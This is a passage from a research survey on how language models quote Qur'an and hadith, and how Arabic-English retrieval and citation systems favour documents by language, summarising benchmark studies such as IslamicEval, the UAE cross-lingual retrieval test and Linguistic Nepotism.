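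Mubarak and colleagues conclude that it would be better to prevent misquotation, for example by making models write from retrieved texts. But retrieval is also difficult. In another part of the competition, systems had to find the verses and hadiths that answer a question, and the best scored 0.34 on a scale where 1 means that every relevant passage comes first.

### What the 2026 edition changed

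*Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) announced a second edition of the competition, in which systems must label verses, hadith wordings, chains of narrators and claimed sources separately. This makes it possible to catch a genuine hadith credited to the wrong collection. The competition accepts only systems built on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Teams had until 1 August 2026 to submit, but the organizers do not appear to have published results yet.

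In *subtask 2*, which covers judging, a system's judgment of the chain or source does not count if the wording of the verse or hadith is wrong. In the organizers' example, a model has altered the words of a verse and cited it as al-Zumar 38 (verse 38 of the chapter al-Zumar). The verse is incorrect, so the scoring leaves out the reference. The rule avoids having to decide what the right source of an invented text would be. However, it also discards useful information, because a reader with a correct reference can look up the verse and discover the misquotation.

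The correction task still requires an exact match. A new task, *subtask 4*, tests whether each citation is relevant to the user's question. Only citations that answer the question directly count as relevant, so an authentic, perfectly quoted verse can still fail. Relevance differs from support because a verse about honesty may fully support a sentence on honesty in an answer to a question about fasting without being relevant to the question.

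Relevance may be hard to score reliably. The label comes from a four-grade scale: direct answer, indirect answer, relevant without answering, and irrelevant. In the 2025 competition, experts used the same scale to assess passages for the search task, and they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.28 for the Qur'an and 0.24 for Hadith, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging the last three grades removes some of the disagreements, but not those about what counts as a direct answer.

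### Abstaining when models disagree

A model that is uncertain about a quotation could decline to judge or correct it, but models seldom do this unprompted. In the Islamic law test by Elmahjub and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained slightly more often than the other models, but only 3.7% of the time.

Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, added abstention to the IslamicEval 2025 tasks without retraining any model. They collected seven outputs for each quotation, from models of different families, and measured how far the outputs disagreed with the majority. The system abstains when disagreement exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on one part of the data, using a statistical bound meant to keep the error rate among the remaining answers below a chosen limit with high probability.

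On the correction task, the system beat the best competition score once it abstained on 14% of the quotations. When it abstained on 44%, it was right on 94% of the rest. Out of 100 misquotations, it would then get about 53 right and 3 wrong, and leave 44 for a person to check. A system that always answers, with 68% accuracy, would get 32 wrong. Abstaining thus removes about 90% of the mistakes, but it also yields about 15 fewer correct results and requires a lot of human work.

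That drawback may be acceptable for scripture. A scholar reviewing a text before publication could check the 44 doubtful cases, but a chatbot has nobody to pass them to, so it would have to withhold the quotation or show it with a warning. Some of the 53 correct results are also probably findings that no original exists, which identify a false quotation but don't provide a true one.

The evidence is preliminary. The organizers have not released the answers to the test set, so Rushdi and colleagues used the development set, which for this task comes from only 50 model answers. This makes their comparison with the competition scores indirect. Disagreement between models also cannot reveal an error that most of them share, such as attributing a popular saying to the Prophet, as many websites wrongly do.

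### Vague attribution in consumer chatbots

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings, because it reports that chatbots rarely invented references, though they often left them vague or incomplete. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom chose their own consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek, and asked them everyday questions in English, such as what invalidates a prayer or what the Prophet said about anger.

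Answers commonly used phrases such as "scholars have said" without naming a scholar or a school of law, which gives the reader nothing to look up. They also named a collection without giving the number of the hadith. One answer credited "Allah is Kind and loves kindness in all matters" to Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim. Sahih al-Bukhari alone contains more than 7,000 hadiths, so the name of the collection does little to help a reader find the passage.

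Akbar and colleagues describe problems as "common", "frequent" or "rare" without giving counts. They base their conclusions on the five of ten question sets that had complete responses. Participants chose which chatbots to use, so differences between the chatbots may also reflect who used them and how. The study is good evidence that vague attribution occurs in ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often.

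The two sets of findings are compatible, mainly because they measure different failures. IslamicEval 2025 annotators checked the wording of quotations and ignored missing references. An answer that quoted a hadith perfectly and added only "reported by al-Bukhari" would pass there, but Akbar and colleagues would call its reference incomplete. An answer with a full reference and one wrong Arabic word would fail in IslamicEval, though the error might go unnoticed in an English version. Akbar and colleagues also used "rare" for references that looked authentic but could not be traced. They do not report comparing each quotation with the original, so they may have missed some fabrications.

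The conditions also differed. Mubarak and colleagues instructed their models to cite evidence, which pushes a weak model to produce a quotation whether or not it has learned one. Most of the everyday questions let chatbots answer in general terms. Consumer products also run much stronger models. Akbar and colleagues note that scores on *IslamicMMLU* ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than reproducing a verse, but the gap suggests that newer models have learned these texts far better. As models improve, vague references may become a bigger problem than invented ones, at least for famous verses and hadiths.

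### Why English quotations need a different check

A program can compare an Arabic verse with the Qur'an letter by letter, but an English quotation has no single text to match because several translations are in wide use. For verse 1:2, Marmaduke Pickthall has "Praise be to Allah, Lord of the Worlds", while Abdullah Yusuf Ali ends the verse with "the Cherisher and Sustainer of the worlds". Both are acceptable quotations, but a program that checked only Pickthall's version would reject Yusuf Ali's. A model may also blend two translations into a sentence that no translator wrote but that conveys the verse accurately. A person then has to judge whether the meaning is right, as with any quotation translated from another language.

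Translation into English can hide some errors in Arabic quotations. For example, the correct and incorrect forms of the hadith about the keys of the unseen have the same translation, so an English answer based on the incorrect form would look correct. If an evaluator counted misquotations in both languages, Arabic could look worse simply because the check is stricter. A fairer comparison would check in both languages whether the quotation corresponds to a real verse or hadith, whether the reference is right and whether the meaning is intact. It would report the accuracy of the exact Arabic wording separately.

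Vague references are probably a bigger problem for English readers than for Arabic readers. Someone with an accurate Arabic quotation can usually find the source by searching for its words, but an English paraphrase may match nothing online.

Even in Arabic, the result of letter-by-letter matching depends on the reference text. The Qur'an has several accepted readings, which differ in some vowels and letters. In verse 1:4, the Hafs reading, the most widespread today, calls God "Master" (*mālik*) of the Day of Judgment, while the Warsh reading, common in North Africa, has "King" (*malik*). A checker that used only a Hafs text would mark a correct Warsh quotation as an error.

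### What is known about Arabic and English

Both editions of IslamicEval use only Arabic questions and answers, while Akbar and colleagues used only English. The difference between their results therefore doesn't show whether Arabic readers get worse quotations than English readers.

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 3,810 questions in both Arabic and English. An automatic judge graded short answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most of the models, all open and fairly small, scored below 30%. The researchers then gave models access to the Arabic text of the Qur'an. Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 22% to 39% with an ordinary search step. It reached 49% when the model could search repeatedly and open individual verses before answering, and the gap between Arabic and English narrowed. Looking up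 the source thus seems to reduce the language difference as well as improve overall accuracy. But the judge graded the answers, not the quotations in them, and more than a quarter of the questions concern inheritance law, where the answer is often a calculated share.

The drop in Arabic that Atif and colleagues found also concerns the correctness of religious rulings. Maragha tested citations in both languages, but that test covered chapter and verse numbers. No published study appears to have asked a model the same religious questions in Arabic and English and then checked the scripture it quoted.

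## Search over mixed Arabic and English documents

Looking up a source helps only if the search finds it. Many governments and companies store some documents in English and others in the local language, so the answer to an Arabic question may be in an English document, or the reverse.

### How a retriever compares texts in two languages

A typical retriever turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does this once, in advance. When a question arrives, it turns the question into a vector as well and ranks the passages by how close they are to it. The usual measure of closeness, as Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking*, explain, is cosine similarity:

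cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Multilingual retrievers learn to give a text and its translation similar vectors, but a text's language still affects its vector. In *LAReQA*, Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish two levels of alignment between languages. Under weak alignment, the Arabic passage closest to an English question is the most relevant of the Arabic passages. Strong alignment also requires every relevant passage to be closer to the question than every irrelevant one, whatever their languages. A retriever with only weak alignment works well when all the documents are in one language, but can still fail when the languages are mixed.

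Suppose someone asks in English how soon an employer must pay a departing worker, and only an Arabic passage has the answer. That passage scores 0.80, and no other Arabic passage scores above 0.70. But 25 English passages about wages in general score between 0.82 and 0.85, partly because they share the question's language. A system that keeps only the 20 highest-scoring passages would discard the answer, even though it is easily the best match in Arabic.

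### A test that separates the two languages

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) at the Technology Innovation Institute measured how often this happens with documents from the United Arab Emirates. They used 390 laws and a smaller set of official travel advice, all available in parallel Arabic and English versions. For each document, they kept one version, chosen at random, and removed the other. An AI tool then wrote about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on the travel advice, each answerable from a single document. The language of each question was also chosen at random, regardless of the document's language.

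In an ordinary collection, the Arabic and English documents may cover different subjects, so a retriever may miss Arabic documents because of their subject rather than their language. Alrajeh's comparison of Saudi and European law has this problem. Randomly assigning a language to each document makes the two groups alike on average. Because the question language is independent of the document language, the four combinations of the two are also about equally common. Each document exists in only one language, so the system can't retrieve a translation that matches the question's language.

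The team tested two widely used open retrievers, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-large (M-E5). Each retriever selected 20 passages, a second model (the reranker) picked the best five, and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct wrote an answer from those. An automatic judge checked whether any of the 20 passages contained the answer and whether the final answer was correct. Native speakers agreed with its grading of answers, or found the case debatable, at least 95% of the time in both languages.

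These are the results for the laws, with margins of error of 3 to 5 points:

| Question | Document | BGE-M3: evidence found | BGE-M3: correct answers | M-E5: evidence found | M-E5: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |

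M-E5 did badly whenever the question and the document were in different languages. BGE-M3 failed only when an English question needed an Arabic document. The travel advice showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop for BGE-M3. There, BGE-M3 found the evidence for 79% of English questions about Arabic documents, against 91% to 93% for the other language combinations.

In this test, Arabic questions did no worse than English ones overall. Averaged over both document languages, BGE-M3 found the legal evidence for about 90% of Arabic questions and 71% of English ones. M-E5 found it for about 70% and 65%.

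That result depends on the even split of documents. If nine out of ten questions concerned English documents and the rates in the table still held, M-E5 would find the evidence for about 55% of Arabic questions and 83% of English ones, while BGE-M3 would find it for about 89% and 83%. These are rough estimates because the rates would probably shift as the mixture changed, but they show that the choice of retriever can determine which group of users gets worse results.

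Retrieval also doesn't explain the whole gap in answer accuracy. When English questions concerned Arabic laws, BGE-M3 found the evidence 56% of the time, but only 30% of the answers were correct. Even if every correct answer came from a successful search, only about 54% of successful searches led to a correct answer, compared with 79% for English questions about English laws. M-E5 shows almost the same difference, so the reranker or the answering model probably also handles English questions about Arabic laws poorly. The travel questions show no comparable loss.

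### Searching only the right language

A retriever could fail on mixed languages because it can't match an English question to an Arabic passage, or because it can't compare Arabic passages with English ones. To find out which, Amiraz and colleagues repeated the search using only documents in the same language as the correct document. The question could still be in the other language.

Both retrievers then did almost equally well on all four combinations. They could match questions to passages across languages, and failed mainly when passages in both languages were ranked together for the same 20 places. In the invented example, the passage about the departing worker would now come first. Removing half the documents makes any search easier, but that alone wouldn't explain why the mixed combinations improved more than the others.

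Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, found the same contrast with general reading passages. When all the documents were in one language, the language of the question made little difference. When the documents were a mixture of Arabic and English, the team checked whether both versions of the right passage appeared in the top 10 results. With a smaller version of M-E5, both appeared for 15% of English questions and 9% of Arabic ones. With BGE-M3, the figures were 60% and 66%.

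Researchers disagree about which language retrievers favor. Hong and colleagues conclude that most favor English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) attributes most of the apparent preference for English to the language the evidence is in, and finds that retrievers favor the language of the question. The UAE results support this for M-E5, which did worse when the question and evidence were in different languages, whichever language the question was in. BGE-M3 favored English for English questions but showed no clear preference for Arabic questions. The evidence in that study was evenly split between the two languages, so its distribution can't explain the difference.

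### Retrieving equally from both languages

Nobody knows in advance which language holds the answer, so a real system has to search both. Amiraz and colleagues took the 10 best Arabic passages and the 10 best English ones. With this change, the share of questions for which the search found evidence rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points for BGE-M3 and about 20 for M-E5. On the laws, that would bring M-E5 from 67% to roughly the level BGE-M3 reaches with the same change. Results did not get significantly worse when the question and documents were in the same language.

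Splitting the places equally between the two languages is likely to do more harm when one language has little useful material. If a collection has thousands of English reports and a few Arabic press releases, half the places go to press releases, and any English passage ranked 11th to 20th is lost. Questions that need evidence from many English documents would suffer most. The reranker can keep weak Arabic passages away from the answering model, but it can't restore the lost English ones. A system could keep them by taking 20 passages from each language, but this would double the reranking work. Amiraz and colleagues leave uneven mixtures and collections in more than two languages as an open problem.

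Other remedies don't require a fixed share for each language:

- **Translating the question.** Amiraz and colleagues also report substantial improvements from this. But translation may not help equally in both directions. *When Does Mixing Help* (2026) found that adding English to Chinese questions improved the search for Chinese documents, while adding Chinese to English questions made the search for English documents worse.
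- **Translating the documents.** Goworek and colleagues found that this brought little benefit to retrievers already trained to search across languages.
- **Retraining the retriever.** Hong and colleagues trained on only 2,800 English questions with documents in both languages. For the smaller M-E5, the share of questions with both versions in the top 10 rose from 15% to 60% in English and from 9% to 54% in Arabic.
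- **Correcting the vectors.** Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, averaged the difference between the vectors of a passage and its translation over 533,000 pairs. They then subtracted some or all of this average from the vectors of the non-English documents. With English questions, M-E5's top 20 included 69% of the relevant documents in other languages, up from 54%. BGE-M3 barely changed, which suggests that its remaining errors are not a simple offset between languages.

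### Newer retrievers and combined search

M-E5 dates from 2023 and BGE-M3 from 2024, and some newer retrievers handle mixed languages better. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on passages available in several languages. In the test with 12 languages, including Arabic, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 92 out of 100 for ranking relevant passages highly whatever their language, compared with 88 for BGE-M3 and 70 for M-E5. But M-E5 ranked the version in the question's language above all its translations 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen3 and 64% for BGE-M3. These are averages over all the languages, so they don't show how well the newer models would do on Arabic and English law.

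*MLAIRE* also argues for some preference for passages in the question's language. If the same passage exists in Arabic and English, an Arabic reader can check the Arabic version more easily. The preference does harm when it ranks an irrelevant Arabic passage above a relevant English one. No document in the UAE study's collection had a translation there, so the preference could only do harm in that study.

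Keyword search, which many systems combine with vector search, can fail across languages. Mihajlovic (2026), in *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures in Bilingual Public Service*, tested searches over 22 short descriptions of UAE public services. When the descriptions were in both languages, the best combined search ranked a correct description first for 33 of 36 Arabic questions. When they were only in English, it did so for 16 of the 36 Arabic questions and all 36 English ones.

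Much of the drop came from how the system merged the two rankings. Each search gave a description 1/(60 + rank) points. An Arabic question shares few or no words with an English text, so many descriptions tied at zero in the keyword search, and the system ranked these by document number. If the right description comes first in the vector search but tenth by document number, it gets 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307 points. A wrong one that comes third in the vector search and first by document number gets 1/63 + 1/61 ≈ 0.0323, so it ranks higher. Leaving out the keyword scores of zero raised the result from 16 to 28. The test is small, and no independent expert checked its Arabic questions, but the mistake would be easy to make in a real system.

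### What a failed search does to citations

Search sets an upper limit on citation accuracy because a model can't correctly cite a document it was never shown, and, as Mihajlovic points out, no later step can recover a document that an earlier filter has removed. In the UAE study, with BGE-M3, at most 56% of the answers to English questions about Arabic laws could have cited a retrieved passage containing the answer. The study did not measure citations, and its instructions told the answering model not to refer to the passages, so it doesn't show whether a model cites the right document when it has several to choose from.

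Without search, the UAE system's model answered 27% of the legal questions correctly. With search, it answered only about 10% correctly when the search failed to find legal evidence. Those questions may have been harder, but the instruction to use only the retrieved passages probably also kept the model from using what it had learned in training. If a system like this had to cite its sources, it might attach an irrelevant law to a correct answer from its training, or accurately cite a law that doesn't settle the question.

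The AI might also reply that it found no source, even though one exists in the other language. That reply is right when nobody has published a source, so the user can't tell the two cases apart and may wrongly conclude that no law covers the question.

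## Which document a model cites when the documents differ in language

When a search returns documents in both Arabic and English, the model must choose which to cite. Citation counts are a poor measure of whether language affects that choice. Suppose a model retrieves five Arabic and five English articles about a drought, then cites the English ones eight times and the Arabic ones twice. The model may favor English, or the English articles may contain more of what the user asked for. Some of the ten citations may also be wrong, so they are weak evidence of where the information came from.

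In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by testing only citations they had verified and changing only the language of the cited document.

### Changing the language of one document

The experiment used 270 English questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, for example of how fingerprint unlocking works on phones. People had already collected a few short English documents as evidence for each question, about 3.5 on average. The test had these steps:

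1. Google Translate produced versions of every document in Arabic and seven other languages.
2. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short report on each question from the English documents, citing one document by number after each sentence.
3. Three other models picked the document that best supported each sentence, and an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one text implies another) checked the citation. The team kept a sentence only if at least two of the three models agreed with o3 and the entailment model confirmed the support. This left 792 statements.
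4. The model under test received the question, the documents and one statement, followed by an opening bracket where the document number belongs. The team then replaced the cited document with a translation, left the others in English and ran the test again.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a digit, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Ki and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the right document number was the most probable next token. Let *cᵢ* be the right number for statement *i*, and *ĉᵢ*(*ℓ*) the model's choice when the cited document is in language *ℓ*. Citation accuracy over *n* statements is then

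Acc(*ℓ*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ĉᵢ*(*ℓ*) = *cᵢ*]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two numbers match and 0 if they don't. The gap between a language and English is

Δ(*ℓ*) = Acc(*ℓ*) − Acc(English)

Suppose a statement about fingerprint sensors is supported by document 2 of three. A model that cites document 2 when all three are in English, but document 3 when document 2 is in Arabic, is scored as correct the first time and wrong the second. Llama-3.3 70B cited the correct document for 85.9% of 792 statements (about 680) when everything was in English, and for 67.3% (about 533) when the correct document was in Arabic. That is a drop of 18.6 percentage points, or about 147 fewer correct citations.

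The tested models only had to attribute a sentence that o3 had written, rather than write their own answers. This makes the measurement precise but the task simpler than in a real system.

### English questions

All six models cited most accurately when the cited document was in English. The last column comes from a separate run in which every document was in Arabic.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Swahili | All documents in Arabic |
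|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 59.5% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 30.4% | 51.1% |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 43.2% | 22.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 54.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 77.4% |

The average drop was about 9 points for French, 13 for Arabic and 24 for Swahili. Drops were generally larger for languages with fewer speakers and smaller Wikipedias. Neither model size nor multilingual training prevented the drop. The largest of the six models lost the most in Arabic, and Aya23 lost 17 points even though it officially supports Arabic.

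About two-thirds of the Arabic gap seems to come from difficulty in matching an English sentence to an Arabic document, and only a third from competition with English documents. When every document was in Arabic, the models still scored about 9 points below their English results on average, compared with 13 when the other documents were in English. Llama-3.3 70B is the exception, since competition accounts for 10 of its 18.6 points. Ki and colleagues interpret these gaps as a preference for English, and take the last column as evidence that the preference persists when the other documents are no longer in English, but there is no English document to prefer when every document is in Arabic.

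For all six models, the gap between English and the other languages was widest when the cited document was neither first nor last. Models already tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input, and a change of language makes this worse.

### When the model settles on a document

A model computes each token in a series of layers. Ki and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts the model's state after each layer into a prediction, as if the computation stopped there. The first 17 of Llama-3.1 8B's 32 layers produced no document numbers. Right and wrong numbers both appeared around layers 18 to 20 and peaked at layer 22. After that, the count of wrong numbers stayed level, while right numbers kept replacing tokens that were not document numbers. So once the model has predicted the wrong document, it rarely changes its prediction. It does not start with an English document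 and then correct itself.

The evidence that early errors persist is strongest in the two Llama models. Qwen-3 14B produced document numbers only in its last three layers, too late to show whether an early error persists. The results are also totals for each layer, so a total that stays steady across layers could hide some statements switching from right to wrong while others switch from wrong to right.

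van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how the same Llama-3.1 8B decides whether to cite a document at all. They ran English questions once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also occurred in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word itself, where one would expect to see the document being used, was less decisive.

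If models choose between documents in a similar way, an English sentence about Uganda would match an English document more easily than an Arabic one, where the name is written أوغندا. This would explain why models do worse with Arabic documents even when there are no English ones to choose from, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Arabic questions

To see whether models favor English or the language of the question, Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write new reports in each language from the translated documents. They then tested four arrangements of documents. These are the results for Arabic questions:

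| Model | All documents Arabic | Cited Arabic, rest English | Cited English, rest Arabic | All documents English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.6% | 65.8% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63.5% | 62.6% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| Aya23 8B | 46.4% | 51.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.2% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 82.3% | 85.9% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82.8% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

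Four of the six models did best when the cited document was in Arabic and the rest were in English. Across all eight languages, the corresponding arrangement was best in 28 of 48 combinations of model and language. A document in the language of the question seems easiest to pick out when the others are in a different language.

The preference for citing documents in the question's language is weaker for Arabic questions than for English ones. When the remaining documents matched the question's language, putting the document to be cited in the other language lowered citation accuracy by about 3 points on average for Arabic questions and 13 for English questions. Llama-3.3 70B cited English documents slightly more accurately even when the question was in Arabic.

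A second test with Arabic questions found a much larger effect. It used 100 questions and Wikipedia passages originally written in Arabic, both from the MIRACL dataset, along with English translations of the passages. All six models cited more accurately when the cited passage was in Arabic, by 9 to 20 percentage points. Gemma-3 27B, for example, scored 82.3% with the Arabic passage and 64.2% with the English one.

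The two results differ partly because of which language version was the original. In the second test, the English passages were machine translations, which may have made them harder to match. In the first test, the Arabic documents were the translations, and most models still did better with them. The smaller effect in the first test is therefore more convincing evidence that language itself matters, although the true size of the effect may be anywhere between the two results.

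These tests cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's, because the question and the statement were always in the same language. In the first test, o3 also wrote its Arabic statements from the Arabic documents, so the statements and documents probably shared vocabulary. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, pasting in four words was enough to redirect some citations, which suggests that shared vocabulary could affect which document a model cites. When someone asks in Arabic but wants the answer in English, the choice of document may depend on the language of the answer rather than the question.

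As in search, a preference for Arabic documents does harm when only an English document supports the claim. Suppose a hospital's search for a drug returns an English clinical guideline that gives the dose and three Arabic leaflets that don't. An answer in Arabic might state the right dose but cite a leaflet. If only an Arabic document gave the dose, an answer in English might likewise cite an English document that doesn't give it.

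### A relevant document against an irrelevant one

Every document in the tests so far was relevant to the answer, but real searches also return documents that are on topic and don't answer the question. Ki and colleagues therefore took 231 English questions from MIRACL and, for each question, gave the models one passage that answered it and one that did not.

One question was how long the Omo River is. A model cited the irrelevant English passage, which described the rivers that flow into the Omo, instead of the relevant Korean passage, which gave the length as 760 kilometers.

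Five of the six models did worse when the relevant passage was in Arabic and the irrelevant one in English than when both were in English. The drops ranged from 1 to 6 points, while Aya23 improved by 2. All six did better when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one in Arabic. Gemma-3 27B scored 94.4% with both passages in English, 88.7% with only the relevant one in Arabic, and 97.0% with only the irrelevant one in Arabic.

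Language changes some of the models' citations in these results, but relevance determines most of them. Ki and colleagues conclude that "language itself exerts a stronger influence than document relevance", which is a stronger claim than the figures support. If it were true, models would cite the irrelevant English passage most of the time, and accuracy would fall below 50%. Gemma-3 27B still chose the relevant Arabic passage for about 205 of the 231 questions, only 13 fewer than when both passages were in English. In 7 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy did not fall.

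When the question was not in English, accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one was in the language of the question. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025) found a similar but slight effect on the answers themselves. Irrelevant passages in any language made the answers of four small models worse, and passages in the language of the question made them slightly worse than others did.

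Qi and colleagues' main finding seems more favorable to the models. Across 48 languages, models were good at extracting facts from a passage in another language, but often answered in the passage's language instead of the user's. The language of the question predicted accuracy better than the language of the passage did. The study measured answers, not citations, so both studies can be right. A model may take a fact from an Arabic passage and then cite an English one. Accuracy did drop somewhat with foreign passages, partly because the scoring required an exact match and so rejected names spelled slightly differently.

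### How much machine translation explains

In the main test, every non-English document was a machine translation, and the citation checks used only the English versions. If Google Translate lost the detail that supported a statement, the document counted as correct would no longer support it, and a model that cited another one would unfairly lose a point.

Ki and colleagues tested whether the estimated quality of each translation correlated with citation accuracy. For Arabic documents they found almost no correlation, with values between −0.03 and 0.02. But when they repeated the experiment with a second translator, TowerInstruct 7B, citation accuracy for Arabic fell sharply. Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy dropped from 67.3% with Google's translations to 21.1%, and no model scored above 27%. The new Arabic translations also had much lower quality scores.

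The team correctly points out that English still came first with both translators, but the collapse also shows that translation quality can have a far larger effect than the gap they set out to measure. The missing correlation may only mean that Google's translations were too similar in quality, or the automatic scores too crude, to show a link. Poor translation may therefore explain some of the 13-point gap for Arabic. The test with original Arabic passages does not settle this, because its questions were in Arabic.

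Predicting a single token is also a narrow test, since a model might, for example, have put the right number in a different format. When the team allowed only valid document numbers, the drop for Arabic remained, at 7 to 21 points. But Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy in English fell from 85.9% to 51.0%, which is odd because ruling out other tokens should not lower a score. A document number that ranks first among all tokens also ranks first among the valid numbers, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

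A test of complete reports had a similar result. Llama-3.3 70B wrote English reports from documents retrieved in Chinese, Persian and Russian. When the team first translated all the documents into English, the citations fully supported 34% of the sentences that needed one. When the team left the documents in one of the languages untranslated, the figure was 13% to 28%. The test did not include Arabic.

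### Newer models and conflicting documents

The six models are all open and date from 2024 and 2025. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Ki led with a different team, includes much stronger models. It used facts that appear in a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali but not in the English article on the same subject. Each fact was more recent than the tested model's training data. The model received both articles, answered a question in one of the two languages and cited an article.

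In a second version of the test, the team added a conflicting fact to the English article. The Japanese article on Cinnamoroll, a cartoon character, dates the launch of its YouTube channel to 3 March 2023, for example, and the altered English article gives 7 April. The table shows how often models cited the article that was not in English:

| Model | Fact missing in English: question in the article's language | Fact missing in English: question in English | Articles conflict: question in the article's language | Articles conflict: question in English |
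|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 79% | 59% | 66% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97% | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| Grok-4.3 | 97% | 95% | 80% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 90% | 20% |

When only one article contained the fact, the newer models almost always cited it, whatever the language of the question. This test resembles the earlier one of relevance against language, but the effect of language has nearly disappeared. The test did not include Arabic, but it did include Bengali, whose Wikipedia is only about a tenth the size of the Arabic one, so the newer models would probably handle Arabic articles about as well.

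When the articles disagreed, the models mostly followed the one in the language of the question, and GPT-5.5 did so more strongly than the small Llama model. The models still mostly did this after the two facts were swapped between the articles, so the pattern does not depend on which article held the original fact.

Suppose an Arabic newspaper and an English news agency report different death tolls for an earthquake. A user who asks in Arabic would probably get the newspaper's figure with a link to the newspaper, and a user who asks in English would get the agency's. Each source supports the answer that cites it, so an evaluator who checks only for support would accept both answers. The evaluator would have to compare the two answers to notice that they disagree.

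Models also seldom mention such disagreements. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) placed two contradictory sentences in collections of news articles in two languages and asked 12 models for a name. When the articles totaled about 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers. The instruction to give only the name discouraged longer replies, but the models still left most conflicts unmentioned when the researchers removed it.

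Östling and Kurfalı also swapped the languages of the two sentences to see whether the answer changed. The models tended to choose the sentence in the language of the question, as in the Wikipedia test. The most consistent pattern was a bias against Russian, and with the longest inputs the models also favored Chinese, so they did not simply favor English. The five languages did not include Arabic.

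In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, Choi, George and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 400 questions in nine languages, including Arabic. They translated all the evidence into the language of the question, so the models never had to choose between documents in different languages. They compared the sources cited in English with those cited in each other language by dividing the number cited in both languages by the number cited in either. If a model cites sources 1, 2 and 3 in English and only 1 and 2 in Arabic, the overlap is 2/3.

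The average overlap was 77% to 79%, and no language did consistently worse than the others. Some of the remaining difference would probably also appear between two runs in the same language. So when all the evidence is in the user's language, asking in Arabic seems to change the choice of sources only modestly. No one has yet tested how today's leading models choose between Arabic and English documents in the same input.

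### Remedies

Translating all the documents into one language removes the choice between languages. This helped in the test of complete English reports, but the best target language for Arabic questions is less clear. In the test with four arrangements, four of the six models cited more accurately when all the documents were in Arabic, and the other two when all were in English. Translation can also introduce errors, and a reader who follows the link will still find the untranslated original.

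Another approach is to change which passages reach the model. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that rerankers, which select the final passages after a search, favor English and the language of the question. For Arabic questions, Llama-3.1 8B scored 33 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones. When the team tried the passages in each language separately and kept the best answer, the score was 54. This is an optimistic upper limit, because a real system has no way to identify the best answer.

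Wang and colleagues then trained a reranker on passages that had led models to good answers, regardless of the passages' language. This reduced the bias and improved answers across languages. They did not measure citations, but a model that receives the right passage at least has a chance to cite it.

The *Waldo* study modified the answering models themselves, testing three small open models on conflicting articles. Before these changes, the models gave the original fact about 60 points more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained it. Switching off the eight attention heads (small components of the model) most associated with this pattern reduced the gap by only about 5 points. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples reduced it to less than 2 points.

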